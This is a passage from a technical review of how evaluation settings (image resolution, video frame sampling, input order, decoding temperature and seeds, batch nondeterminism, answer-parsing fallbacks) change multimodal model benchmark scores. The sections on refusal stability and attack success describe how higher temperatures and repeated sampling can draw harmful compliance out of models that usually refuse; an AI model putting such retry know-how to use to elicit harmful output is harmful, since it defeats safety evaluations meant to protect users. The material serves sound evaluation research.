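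In nine of the twelve InternVL fits, $\beta$ reached the edge of the permitted range because the token count hardly varied. Token count is probably the wrong measure for these models, since a 224-pixel image that InternVL has enlarged can produce as many tokens as a 2,048-pixel one while containing far less detail. If a paper reports only the token count, readers can't tell how much detail InternVL's input contained.

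More detail helps only some questions. In about 31% of the pairings of a question with a model series, accuracy averaged below 20% across all model and image sizes. The fitted error floor $e_\infty$ for reading text was close to zero in most kinds of scene, which suggests that larger models and more tokens together could remove nearly all the errors, but it was 78% for reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes.

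*CARES* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the resolution of each image, also finds that simple downscaling lowers accuracy relative to the original resolution. Its method recovers most of the loss. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose as square images grew from 128 pixels a side, then dipped slightly at 2,048. The models also reasoned at greater length about the smaller images. Low resolution could therefore lower accuracy both by hiding details and by making replies long enough to hit the length limit.

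### Sampling video and sound

An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames, so a harness passes only a small sample to the model. *Meta-Video* (Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the sample matters by changing one setting at a time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives accuracy with evenly spaced frames on Video-MME, which includes long videos, and MVBench, which has short clips. The last column shows results for the same number of frames supplied as separate image files.

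| Frames | Video-MME, video file | MVBench, video file | MVBench, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 53.3% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 58.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| 32 | 61.4% | 68.5% | 62.2% |
| 64 | 63.5% | 69.0% | 61.5% |
| 128 | 65.5% | 68.0% | 60.6% |

Increasing the number of frames from 4 to 128 added 15.5 points on Video-MME. On MVBench, the gains stopped at 64 frames, and giving the model separate images worked better than giving it a video when there were few frames, but worse when there were many. The model merges pairs of frames in a video, which halves the visual tokens, but keeps every token for separate images. The extra tokens may help at 4 frames and hurt at 128.

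An evaluator can make this change without knowing it. With four frames, the model scored 24.8% on the researchers' own benchmark when they ran it with Hugging Face's software and 31.0% with vLLM, a faster alternative. They traced the gap to vLLM code that converted videos into separate images. Extracting frames with the torchvision library instead of torchcodec lowered accuracy on MVBench from 59.2% to 49.1% but hardly changed it on Video-MME. The researchers report that the choice of frame-extraction library did not change the ranking of models, but they give scores for each library only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

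In this experiment, lowering the resolution cap on each frame from about 602,000 pixels to about 201,000 changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by only 0.1 points. Questions about what someone did in a clip rarely depend on small print, so this is consistent with the results on high-resolution images. The runs also used only four frames, so missing events may have hurt accuracy more than low resolution did.

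Frame count can change which model ranks higher. Across several benchmarks, InternVL3.5-4B beat Qwen3-VL-4B at every count up to 32, scoring 52.3% to 48.7% at four frames. The order reversed at 64 frames, and at 128 frames Qwen3-VL-4B led by 61.1% to 58.4%.

Published scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Video-MME range from 46.6% to 66.1%, and the paper's abstract attributes this 19.5-point gap to configuration alone. That explanation is unconfirmed, because the scores come from different teams that may have changed many things at once, and nobody has reproduced the gap by changing known settings. It is plausible, though, because changing the frame count under controlled conditions had nearly as large an effect.

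The stated sampling rate may also differ from the actual one. *Video-Index* (2026) nominally samples one frame per second but sends at most 512 frames, so an hour-long video gets about one frame every seven seconds if they are evenly spread. It records the number of frames sent, so readers can work out the actual rate. Some commercial services accept a video file and choose the frames without showing users which ones, so *TOC-Bench* (2026) supplies frames it has already extracted, usually 32.

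The choice of frames can matter as well as their number. One frame per second gives a ten-second clip only ten frames. In experiments by Jahagirdar and colleagues, scores on short clips were 3.4 to 5.0 points lower at this rate than with 32 or 64 evenly spaced frames. Other methods pick frames by their content. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) compares two of these with a fixed rate on four small models and limits both approaches to 96 frames, so a higher limit can't explain a better score.

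These settings cannot affect the answer to a question that the model answers without using the video. On a broad sample of 107 video benchmarks, *Video-Index* reports 66.7% accuracy with the video and 49.1% with only the question and answer options. Accuracy on a benchmark with many such questions will change little with frame count, whether or not the model uses video well.

*TempJail* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing of content within a video can change measured attack success on safety benchmarks, so the evaluator's frame-sampling rate could plausibly change it too.

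Audio has similar settings, such as the sampling rate. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Halving the rate removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of the sound that separates "s" from "f". The recording may then lack the information needed to answer a question about a high-pitched bird call, though a question about the topic of a conversation could probably still be answered. Noise filters and limits on clip length can also remove evidence.

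### Changing the order of the same evidence

Reordering the input removes nothing, so the answer should usually stay the same. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested this on 18 multimodal models, six of them proprietary, with 12 datasets and over 400,000 trials. They presented each item in six random orders and counted a flip if any of the six answers differed. When they reordered answer options, they compared the content of the chosen option, not its letter.

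| What changed places | Average flip rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 9% | 79% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% | 72% |
| Retrieved documents | 26% | 8% | 41% |
| Images in a set | 24% | 10% | 58% |
| Text and images together | 50% | 24% | 84% |

Averaged over the five kinds, flip rates ranged from 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, and more capable models flipped less. The first three rows appear to come from text-only questions, so they describe how multimodal models handle text. The last row is hard to compare with the others because a language model judged whether free-form answers were equivalent. In a check on short answers, judging this way gave flip rates 5 to 11 points higher than comparing answers with the correct one.

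The flip rate also magnifies small inconsistencies, because one differing answer among the six calls counts as a flip. Suppose a model gives its usual answer on 97% of calls, whatever the order. The chance that all six calls agree is about $0.97^6$, or 83%, so the flip rate is about 17% even though order has no effect. Claude Opus 4.7's average flip rate in this study was 17%.

To separate order from this random variation, the researchers ran the original order six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate:

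$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{flip rate with reordering} - \text{flip rate with the same order}$$

They did this at temperature 0 for two Gemini models on a few datasets.

| Test | Model | Same order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% |
| Sets of medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% |
| Passages of medical text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% |
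| Passages of medical text | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% |

On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, reordering the options accounted for 51% to 75% of the flips. The method is sound and gives fairly good evidence of an order effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence for Flash is weaker because each test had fewer than 200 questions, so gaps of four and six points could be due to chance.

The control does not support precise claims about all 18 models. In a separate check with three identical calls, ChatGPT 5.5 gave inconsistent answers on 28.7% of items, more than its average flip rate of 19% under reordering. The two figures may cover different items, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but repetition alone can produce many flips. However, taking a majority vote over three calls for each order changed the proprietary models' flip rates by at most four points. If random variation caused most of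 the flips, voting should have lowered the rates more.

The open models may be the clearer case, even though they had no same-order control at temperature 0. The researchers ran them locally with greedy decoding, which should vary little between identical calls, yet their average flip rates were between 31% and 62%.

Flips partly cancel out in a benchmark score. The two Gemini models had an accuracy of 62.9% with a single order. Choosing the best order for each question would raise this to 67.4%, and choosing the worst would lower it to 58.0%, but ordinary evaluations don't choose orders this way. Paruchuri and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. This lowered the flip rate from 30% to 18% on the medical text but left it at 29% on mathematics questions with pictures.

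### Moving, shrinking and turning an object

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used V2R-Bench to test 21 models from GPT-4o's generation or earlier, varying an object's position, scale, orientation and background within an image. One task was to name an object from 90 classes, and another was to choose an arrow's direction from eight options.

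GPT-4o named 31.5% of objects correctly across positions and 26.7% across backgrounds, while many open models stayed near 6%. The four changes had different effects:

- **Position:** Several models did better near the edges than in the middle. InternVL gave the arrow's direction correctly 30.3% of the time near the edges and 21.6% in the middle.
- **Scale:** Accuracy fell as the object shrank and levelled off once it filled about a hundredth of the image.
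- **Orientation:** Models coped with some angles and failed at others.
- **Context:** Predictions shifted with the background, which suggests that models partly guess an object from its surroundings.

The benchmark's robustness scores are less useful than its accuracy figures. One component of the score is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the variants, so a model that is always wrong gets the maximum for that component. Phi3-Vision has a robustness score of 100 for object orientation, but its accuracy is 1.8%. Some entries also look doubtful, because Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D have identical robustness scores in seven of eight columns although their accuracy differs widely.

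A model may score low here even when the image is readable. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image features that Qwen2-VL passes to its language component, and the classifier named 65.9% of the objects. Qwen2-VL-7B named between 5.9% and 17.5%. If the test images were comparable, the language component received most of the information but the model failed to use it.

### When a different score is the correct one

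One way to interpret a change in score is to ask whether a careful person could still answer from the processed input. Nobody could read the two-pixel digits on the shop door, so a model that fails there has made no avoidable mistake, and one that answers correctly has probably guessed. If a person would give the same answer to the original and processed inputs, the setting should not affect the answer, and a model whose answer changes has a weakness.

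Whether swapping two images changes the correct answer depends on the question. It doesn't if the question asks which animal appears in both, but it does if the question asks about "the second image". Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 items in one dataset for this reason. Reordering retrieved documents is a less clear case. Search engines rank documents by estimated relevance, so a model that gives more weight to the top result is using real information, but the study still counts a resulting change in its answer as a flip.

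Changing the number of frames usually changes the information a model receives. Videos in the LVBench benchmark average 67 minutes. At that length, 128 frames are 32 seconds apart, and a ten-second event can fall between them. On MVBench, however, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64.8% to 60.6% when it received 128 separate images instead of eight. The larger sample covers each clip more densely, so the decline must come from how the model handles a longer input, not from lost evidence.

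For a nuisance setting such as option order, evaluators can average over several random orders and report how much the answers vary. Averaging over frame counts or resolutions would mix different tasks, so a separate score for each setting is more useful. Someone who will deploy a model with eight frames per video needs the score at eight frames, even if another model scores higher at 128 frames.

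## Experiments that change only the decoding settings

With the same prompt and image, a model's reply still depends on how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Researchers study this by repeating requests with a different temperature, seed or length limit, or with no change. In most repeated runs on image benchmarks, accuracy has varied by about a point or less. Refusals seem less stable. In a text-only experiment, 18% to 28% of harmful requests received different verdicts when only temperature and seed changed.

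### How each setting can change a verdict

In the road-sign example, temperature affected one choice, the answer letter. A reply with written reasoning contains hundreds of choices, and a slip in any of them can lead to a wrong answer. If a model picks a sound token with probability $q$ at each of $n$ decisive steps and never recovers from a slip, the chance of a sound reply is

$$q^n$$

With $q$ at 0.99, this is 95% for 5 steps and 61% for 50. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the loss, but *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found the same pattern in a text-only task with nested expressions. Phi-4's accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Accuracy on the most deeply nested expressions fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while on simple ones it stayed between 53% and 63%. Accuracy varied by less than 1.5 points between seeds, too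 little to explain the decline in the average.

The seed determines which of the possible replies the evaluator gets. At temperature 1, about six seeds in ten would give the correct letter on the road-sign item.

Top-p can remove a reply entirely. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 97% of the time and with "Sure" 3% of the time. With top-p at 0.95, the refusal's probability alone exceeds the threshold, so the software discards "Sure" and the model never opens that way. With top-p at 1, an evaluator who draws 100 responses per request has a 95% chance of getting "Sure" at least once.

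A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing a positive score by the penalty. Suppose the correct answer, B, has a raw score of 20.0 and C has 19.5, which gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. If the reply has already mentioned B while describing the signs, a penalty of 1.05 cuts B's score to about 19.0, and C's probability rises to 61%. Greedy decoding then picks C every time. Some software also penalizes tokens that appear in the prompt, so the scores of all four letters fall by the same proportion and their order doesn't change.

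Zhao and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.05 in 96 of their 104 runs and none in the other eight. Their models had to reply with a single letter, so the difference probably had little effect.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so two runs can differ only if the scores do. Scores can differ because computers round the result of each addition, so the way the additions are grouped can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

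A model computes each token's score by adding up many numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the calculation, which depends on how many requests are in the batch. A different order can change the last digit of a score, and if two tokens are almost tied, that can swap their ranking. The model then continues its reply from different text.

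The same sums in the same order give the same result, so rounding alone would not make runs differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the variation that users notice to servers that group each request with other people's requests. The group changes from one run to the next, and users of a commercial service can't see or control it. Fixing the seed only repeats the random draws, so it doesn't remove this variation.

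*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with one text prompt, which Qwen3-8B answered under greedy decoding in five batch contexts: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Four of the outputs matched, but the output from the batch of 8 differed from the 58th token onwards. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't show how often this happens.

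Batch size may matter less than this suggests. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026), 99.3% of token log-probabilities agreed between runs with 8 and 256 concurrent sequences when the software used the same kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. Using different kernels or splitting the model across more processors produced a measurable difference. The two results are compatible if changing the batch size matters mainly when it makes the software switch kernels.

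The number format also has an effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two 16-bit formats on text tasks. The probability of the top token was usually six to eight times as unstable in BF16 as in FP16, which keeps more digits. Zhao and colleagues ran their 26 vision-language models in BF16.

Changing the serving software, the program that runs the model, can also change scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ranks six such programs across 20 pairings of a text model with a benchmark. Hugging Face's transformers library ranks best on average, but vLLM leads if the GSM8K benchmark is left out. No program is reliably best, so an evaluator could inflate a result by choosing one after seeing the scores. In *Attention to Detail*, Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026) varied three options within vLLM over 9,000 text-only runs and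 unexpectedly found that such options can affect accuracy too.

Evaluators who run models themselves can remove much of this variation by using vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which fixes the order of addition. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* reports that this mode ran at 55% of the default speed with 32 concurrent requests.

### How much greedy runs differ

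Individual answers change more than the total score. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with greedy decoding on 6,596 wordings of 902 text-only mathematics questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed. Changes from right to wrong were about as common as the reverse, so accuracy did not shift systematically.

Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature 0 on *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark based largely on footage from fixed cameras. The scores deviated by less than 0.5 points, and the choice of test items was a larger source of error. The repeated runs covered only one 8-billion-parameter model, and three runs give a rough estimate of the variation.

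Many changes in the text, such as "that" in place of "the", are harmless. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that reasoning models may be less stable, because an early change can affect the long chain of reasoning that follows. It cites experiments by Atil and colleagues as evidence that accuracy can move by a few points at fixed settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites the same researchers as finding double-digit swings. Both descriptions could be right if one refers to typical cases and the other to the worst, but neither is a good basis for a general estimate.

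A small error rate matters more when the experiment counts changed answers. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld the text or the images from ten vision-language models and counted how often the answer changed once they restored the missing part. They treat greedy decoding as deterministic in their analysis, though they explain in their appendix why it is not exactly repeatable in vLLM. The median share of answers that changed was 70.1% on one task and 7.4% on another. If 2% of answers changed by themselves, as in the mathematics reruns, this would hardly affect the first figure but could account for about a quarter of the second.

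### Repeated runs on image benchmarks

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of exam questions with pictures, evaluated five proprietary models five times each on 210 questions. The temperature was 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and the paper lists no temperature for o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the standard deviation that would result if every run used a fresh random sample of 210 questions.

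| Model | Mean accuracy | Reported ± | Expected with fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.4% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 79.6% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Dang and colleagues do not define the ± in the table or the text around it. The values look too large to be standard deviations over five runs on the same questions, which is the natural reading. If GPT-4.1 had an independent 60% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, its score on 210 questions would have a standard deviation of only 3.4 points, and a real model at temperature 0 should vary far less.

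Five runs give an imprecise estimate, so 4.0 is possible, but it seems more likely that each run drew new questions, that the ± is a wider interval such as two standard deviations, or that something in the providers' services changed between runs. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much decoding alone matters.

The researchers' conclusion that accuracy is stable and the ranking does not change is true of the averages. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are only 3.9 points apart. If the ± values are standard deviations of independent runs, comparing a single run of each would give the wrong order about one time in four.

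Other repeated runs varied less. *Promptception* measured a deviation of under 0.3 points on 1,500 questions. With only 210 questions, the same instability per question would give a deviation of about 0.8 points, so sample size explains only part of the gap.

*Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports three runs at temperature 0.7 on four image benchmarks. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.7 points for the unmodified model and 1.1 to 1.5 for a version that reasons step by step. The difference may arise because longer replies have more room to diverge, but three runs are too few to establish this. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports five text-only runs at temperature 1.0 on about 300 questions. The standard deviations were mostly 2 points or less, so it would be odd if three models at temperature 0 really varied twice as much.

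### Loops and length limits

Greedy decoding can also make a model's reasoning worse. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 21 multimodal models can find inconsistencies in scientific papers. It uses greedy decoding for most models, but reports that two versions of InternVL3.5 "required a temperature of 0.6 for stable reasoning". GPT-5 ran at 1.0 because its temperature is fixed.

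The setup does not specify what the instability looked like, but repetition loops are a plausible cause. Once a model has written the same sentence several times, the next repetition becomes very likely, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling can break the loop by sometimes choosing a less likely one. Suppose each token of a 20-token loop has a probability of 95% at temperature 1, with a single alternative. At temperature 0.6 this rises to 99.3%, but the model still has a 14% chance of leaving the loop on each pass and a 77% chance of leaving it within ten passes.

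The exception complicates one of the paper's comparisons. InternVL3.5-8B averaged 37.7% and its predecessor InternVL3-8B averaged 32.7%. The researchers present the gap as a benefit of reasoning, but the two models also differ in training and ran at different temperatures. Selch and colleagues ran a better test when they switched reasoning off in the newer model, which lowered its accuracy on one task from 49.5% to 40.6%.

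Javadov and colleagues found that, with thinking enabled, some of their models fell into loops on a large share of items and reached the length limit before answering, so they ran all ten models without thinking. They then repeated the experiment with thinking enabled for the two models that still finished their replies, and the main findings held. This check left out the models that looped, so their behaviour with a higher limit or another temperature remains unknown.

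If the scoring code marks unfinished replies as wrong, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (\text{share finished}) \times (\text{accuracy on finished replies})$$

A model that finishes 85% of its replies and gets 80% of those right scores 68%. Raising the length limit would probably raise the score, but not necessarily to 80%, because the hardest questions may get the longest replies. Some replies might also loop until they reach the limit, however high it is.

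The token limit has almost no effect on accuracy when the model only has to answer with a letter. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most 48 new tokens in most runs and 32 in the rest. Of more than half a million replies, 429 (about 0.08%) reached the limit, and 51 of those contained no letter that the parser could extract. Even if a higher limit had turned all 51 into correct answers, overall accuracy would have risen by about 0.01 percentage points.

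The harness should record why each reply ended, because readers otherwise cannot tell a wrong answer from a reply cut off by the token limit.

### Refusals across temperatures and seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's decision to refuse depends on temperature and seed. Larsen tested four models using only text, although one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also accepts images.

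The 876 harmful requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no attack added. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five seeds each, giving 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Top-p and top-k were off, and responses stopped at 512 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

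A request counts as a flip if its responses do not all have the same label. Across all 20 responses, the flip rate was 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B. The next table gives the flip rate at each temperature, calculated over only the five seeds at that temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
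| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Many flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. The average flip rate over all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal, and to 17.8% when it counted as compliance.

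Some flips come from the judge. Larsen looked for requests on which all five greedy responses were identical, character for character, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses to 643 requests, and the labels differed on one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses to only 154, and the labels differed on nine. Judge noise therefore accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 (11%).

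The true share could be much higher, because this check covers fewer than a fifth of the requests. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would cause about 51 flips by itself. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise. Greedy decoding might not remove all the noise, since *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) examines how a text classifier's output can change with the serving conditions even when the text stays the same. Larsen could not run the check for Qwen 3 8B or Gemma 3 12B.

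A flip rate counts a request as unstable even if only one response in 20 differs, so Larsen also measured how often a single response matches the majority. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of the five responses at the same temperature on 98.7% of requests under greedy decoding. Agreement fell to 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Using three responses at temperature 1.0 raised agreement to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the sampled response is one of the five.

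According to the paper, evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That risk is real for individual requests, but labeling errors partly cancel in the overall refusal rate. If a tenth of the 876 labels were wrong, with errors equally likely in both directions, the rate would typically move by about one percentage point.

Instability also depends heavily on the type of request. Keyword matching identified 112 requests as copyright-related. For 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. These models would probably appear more stable on a benchmark without copyright requests.

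### Why less stable decisions can mean less compliance

Decisions were least stable at temperature 1.0, but the compliance rate was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that high temperatures produce less coherent text that fails to engage with the request. The judge may therefore find less harmful content even if the model is no more cautious. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

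The result could also arise without any loss of coherence, because stability and compliance measure different things. Suppose a model under greedy decoding always complies with 5 of 100 requests and always refuses the other 95. At temperature 1, it complies with those 5 only 40% of the time and with 10 of the others 10% of the time. The average compliance rate falls from 5% to 3%, since

$$\frac{5 \times 0.4 + 10 \times 0.1}{100} = 0.03$$

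But at high temperature, 15 requests have unpredictable outcomes, whereas none did under greedy decoding. Someone who sends every request five times would get a harmful answer to about 9 of the 100 on average, compared with 5 under greedy decoding. A lower compliance rate at high temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model is safer.

Larsen estimates that the median number of tries needed for a harmful answer is two, counting only the 454 pairings of a model with a request in which at least one of the 20 responses complied. None of the responses complied in the other 87% of pairings.

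### Temperature and attack success

Temperature can have a negligible or a large effect on ASR, depending on the attack and the model. Suppose a reply depends on a single choice between refusing and complying, and the model has a 0.01% probability of complying at temperature 1. It refuses under greedy decoding and in almost every sample at temperature 1. If an attack raises the probability to 40%, the model still always refuses under greedy decoding, but it gives a harmful answer in 40% of samples at temperature 1. If the attack raises the probability to 60%, the model always complies under greedy decoding, and a higher temperature lowers the measured ASR.

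The same arithmetic applies to requests sent as images or recordings. Results for one kind of input or attack may not carry over to another, since each can leave the model at a different distance from the point where its response changes.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested three attacks on seven models, using only text. Their main experiments, run at temperature 0, showed that ordinary system prompts can change ASR considerably. The same was true at the other temperatures they tried, but the pattern differed between attacks. Without an attack, none of the seven models gave a harmful answer at temperature 0. Plain requests sometimes succeeded in Larsen's experiment, which included two of the same models. The two studies used different requests and different judges, either of which could explain the different results.

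### Greedy decoding or deployment settings

Greedy decoding is a good choice for experiments that change something else, such as the prompt or the image resolution, because it removes most of the random variation and needs only one run. The variation that remains is usually small compared with the effects of prompts and frame counts. However, *M-GATE* notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0, and InternVL3.5 apparently reasons badly with it. For such models, the developer's recommended temperature is probably fairer, as long as the evaluator reports it and repeats the run.

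Deployment settings are better for estimating what users will experience, since many products sample at a temperature above 0. The evaluator then needs several runs, because sampling makes results vary from run to run. *M-GATE* uses both approaches on its grammar task, with one run at temperature 0 and three at each model's default. It reports the average and the worst result of the three default runs, which helps readers who need to know how bad an unlucky run can be.

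The case for testing at deployment settings is stronger for safety tests. The 98.7% agreement at greedy decoding means one greedy response predicts other greedy responses well, but it doesn't measure how often the model would comply at temperature 1. A greedy test can miss a harmful answer that appears in 40% of samples. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products, which is reasonable if the developer controls the setting. If users can change the temperature, the evaluator should test the whole range available to them, with more responses per request at the higher temperatures.

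## Re-scoring saved answers with different parsers

When a harness re-scores a model's saved replies with different code, any change in accuracy must come from the scorer. Prompt experiments can't isolate the scorer, because a new prompt may change both the model's answer and how easily a parser can find it. Re-scoring also avoids the noise of a second run, so the difference between two scoring rules on the saved items is exact unless one of the rules involves chance.

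In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) re-scored saved answers from eight published benchmarks. On one benchmark, changing the scoring rule moved two models' accuracy by 21 and 22 points but did not change the other three models' scores.

### Five rules for a reply without an answer

The paper's main example comes from MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products. A model is given a picture of a part and the options "Yes" and "No" for whether it is defective. The correct answer is "Yes", but the model outputs "The object is a nail." The parser finds neither option, so the result depends on how the scoring code handles replies without a match.

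| Rule | What the code does | Verdict on the nail reply |
|---|---|---|
| Closest option | Picks the option whose text most resembles the reply | Correct |
| Random guess | Picks any option by chance | Correct half the time |
| Default class | Always picks the same option, such as "Yes" | Correct if the default is "Yes" |
| Abstention | Picks nothing and marks the item wrong | Wrong |
| Likelihood | Ignores the reply and picks the option the model finds most probable | Depends on the model |

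MMAD uses the closest-option rule. Its code calls a standard Python function that counts the characters two strings share in the same order. If the reply has $m$ characters, the option has $n$, and $M$ of them match, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{m+n}$$

The reply has 21 characters. It shares an "e" and an "s" with "Yes", for a similarity of 4/24, or 0.17. It shares only an "o" with "No", for a similarity of 2/23, or 0.09. The function normally rejects matches this weak, but MMAD's code sets the minimum similarity to zero, so it selects "Yes" and marks the reply correct. If the nail had been intact, the same reply would have been marked wrong.

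Over a whole benchmark, the effect of a fallback is

$$\text{accuracy with fallback} - \text{accuracy with abstention} = u \times h$$

where $u$ is the non-compliance rate and $h$ is the share of unparsed replies for which the fallback happens to pick the correct option. For a random guess among $k$ options, $h$ averages $1/k$. A fallback can therefore do most harm on yes/no questions, which are often the easiest ones.

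### What eight released scorers add

Hasan and Lwowski ran five open vision-language models that fit on a single 16 GB graphics card with 4-bit weights: Pixtral-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used greedy decoding, saved one reply per item and applied each benchmark's own scoring code. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Benchmark | What the code does when it finds no option | Non-compliance rate | Points the fallback adds |
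|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD (industrial defects) | Closest option | 0–37% | 0–22.0 |
| OmniMedVQA (medical images) | Closest option | 1–39% | 0.5–8.3 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | Closest option | 0–61% | 0–9.7 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | Random guess | 4–27% | 0.7–8.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | Random guess | 7–84% | 2.7–30.3 |
| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | Default "yes" | 0–5% | 0–2.5 |
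| MathVista (mathematics) | Closest option, after a language model extracts the answer | 1–4% | 0.4–1.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | Abstention | 54–69% | 0 |

On MMAD's 1,670 items, Pixtral scored 65.6% with the closest-option rule and 44.4% with abstention, a gap of 21.2 points. Llama scored 74.1% and 52.2%, a gap of 22.0 points when calculated from unrounded scores. The other three models always answered with a letter, so their scores were the same under both rules.

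By the formula above, the closest-option rule picked the correct answer for about 72% of Pixtral's unparsed replies. It did better than random guessing because it favoured the answer that is correct more often. Pixtral would have scored 44% if unparsed replies were marked wrong, about 59% if they were replaced with random guesses, and 66% under the closest-option rule. Benchmark developers use all three rules.

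MMAD's prompt already tells the model to answer with the option's letter. Pixtral failed to do so on 489 items, and once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The researchers limited replies to 16 tokens, which could have cut some off before the answer, so they repeated the test with a 64-token limit. The gaps shrank to 18.3 points for Pixtral and 17.1 for Llama, so the short limit explains some but not most of the effect.

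A random fallback adds noise even when the replies are fixed. On MMMU, Gemma had the highest non-compliance rate, 27%. Guessing among four options should have added about seven points to its score, but the experiment's single random draw added 4.0. Llama had a lower non-compliance rate, 21%, but its guesses were luckier and added 8.7 points.

The effect on MathVision had to be zero, because the effect is measured against abstention and MathVision's scorer already abstains. The zero therefore doesn't prove, as the paper claims, that the fallback rather than the rambling distorts the scores, even though more than half of the replies had no readable answer. The scorer may still have marked many correct answers wrong, and Hasan and Lwowski concede that a zero here does not mean the extraction is accurate.

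### Answers that the code misses or replaces

Some replies contain an answer that the scorer fails to extract. ScienceQA's parser accepts only the exact form "The answer is B.", but most of the models wrote "The answer is (B)." Of the 507 Llama replies that the parser could not read, 460 used the bracketed form. Accepting both forms and marking all other replies wrong raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%, moving it from last place to fourth. Random guesses had supplied about 30 of the original 44.8 points.

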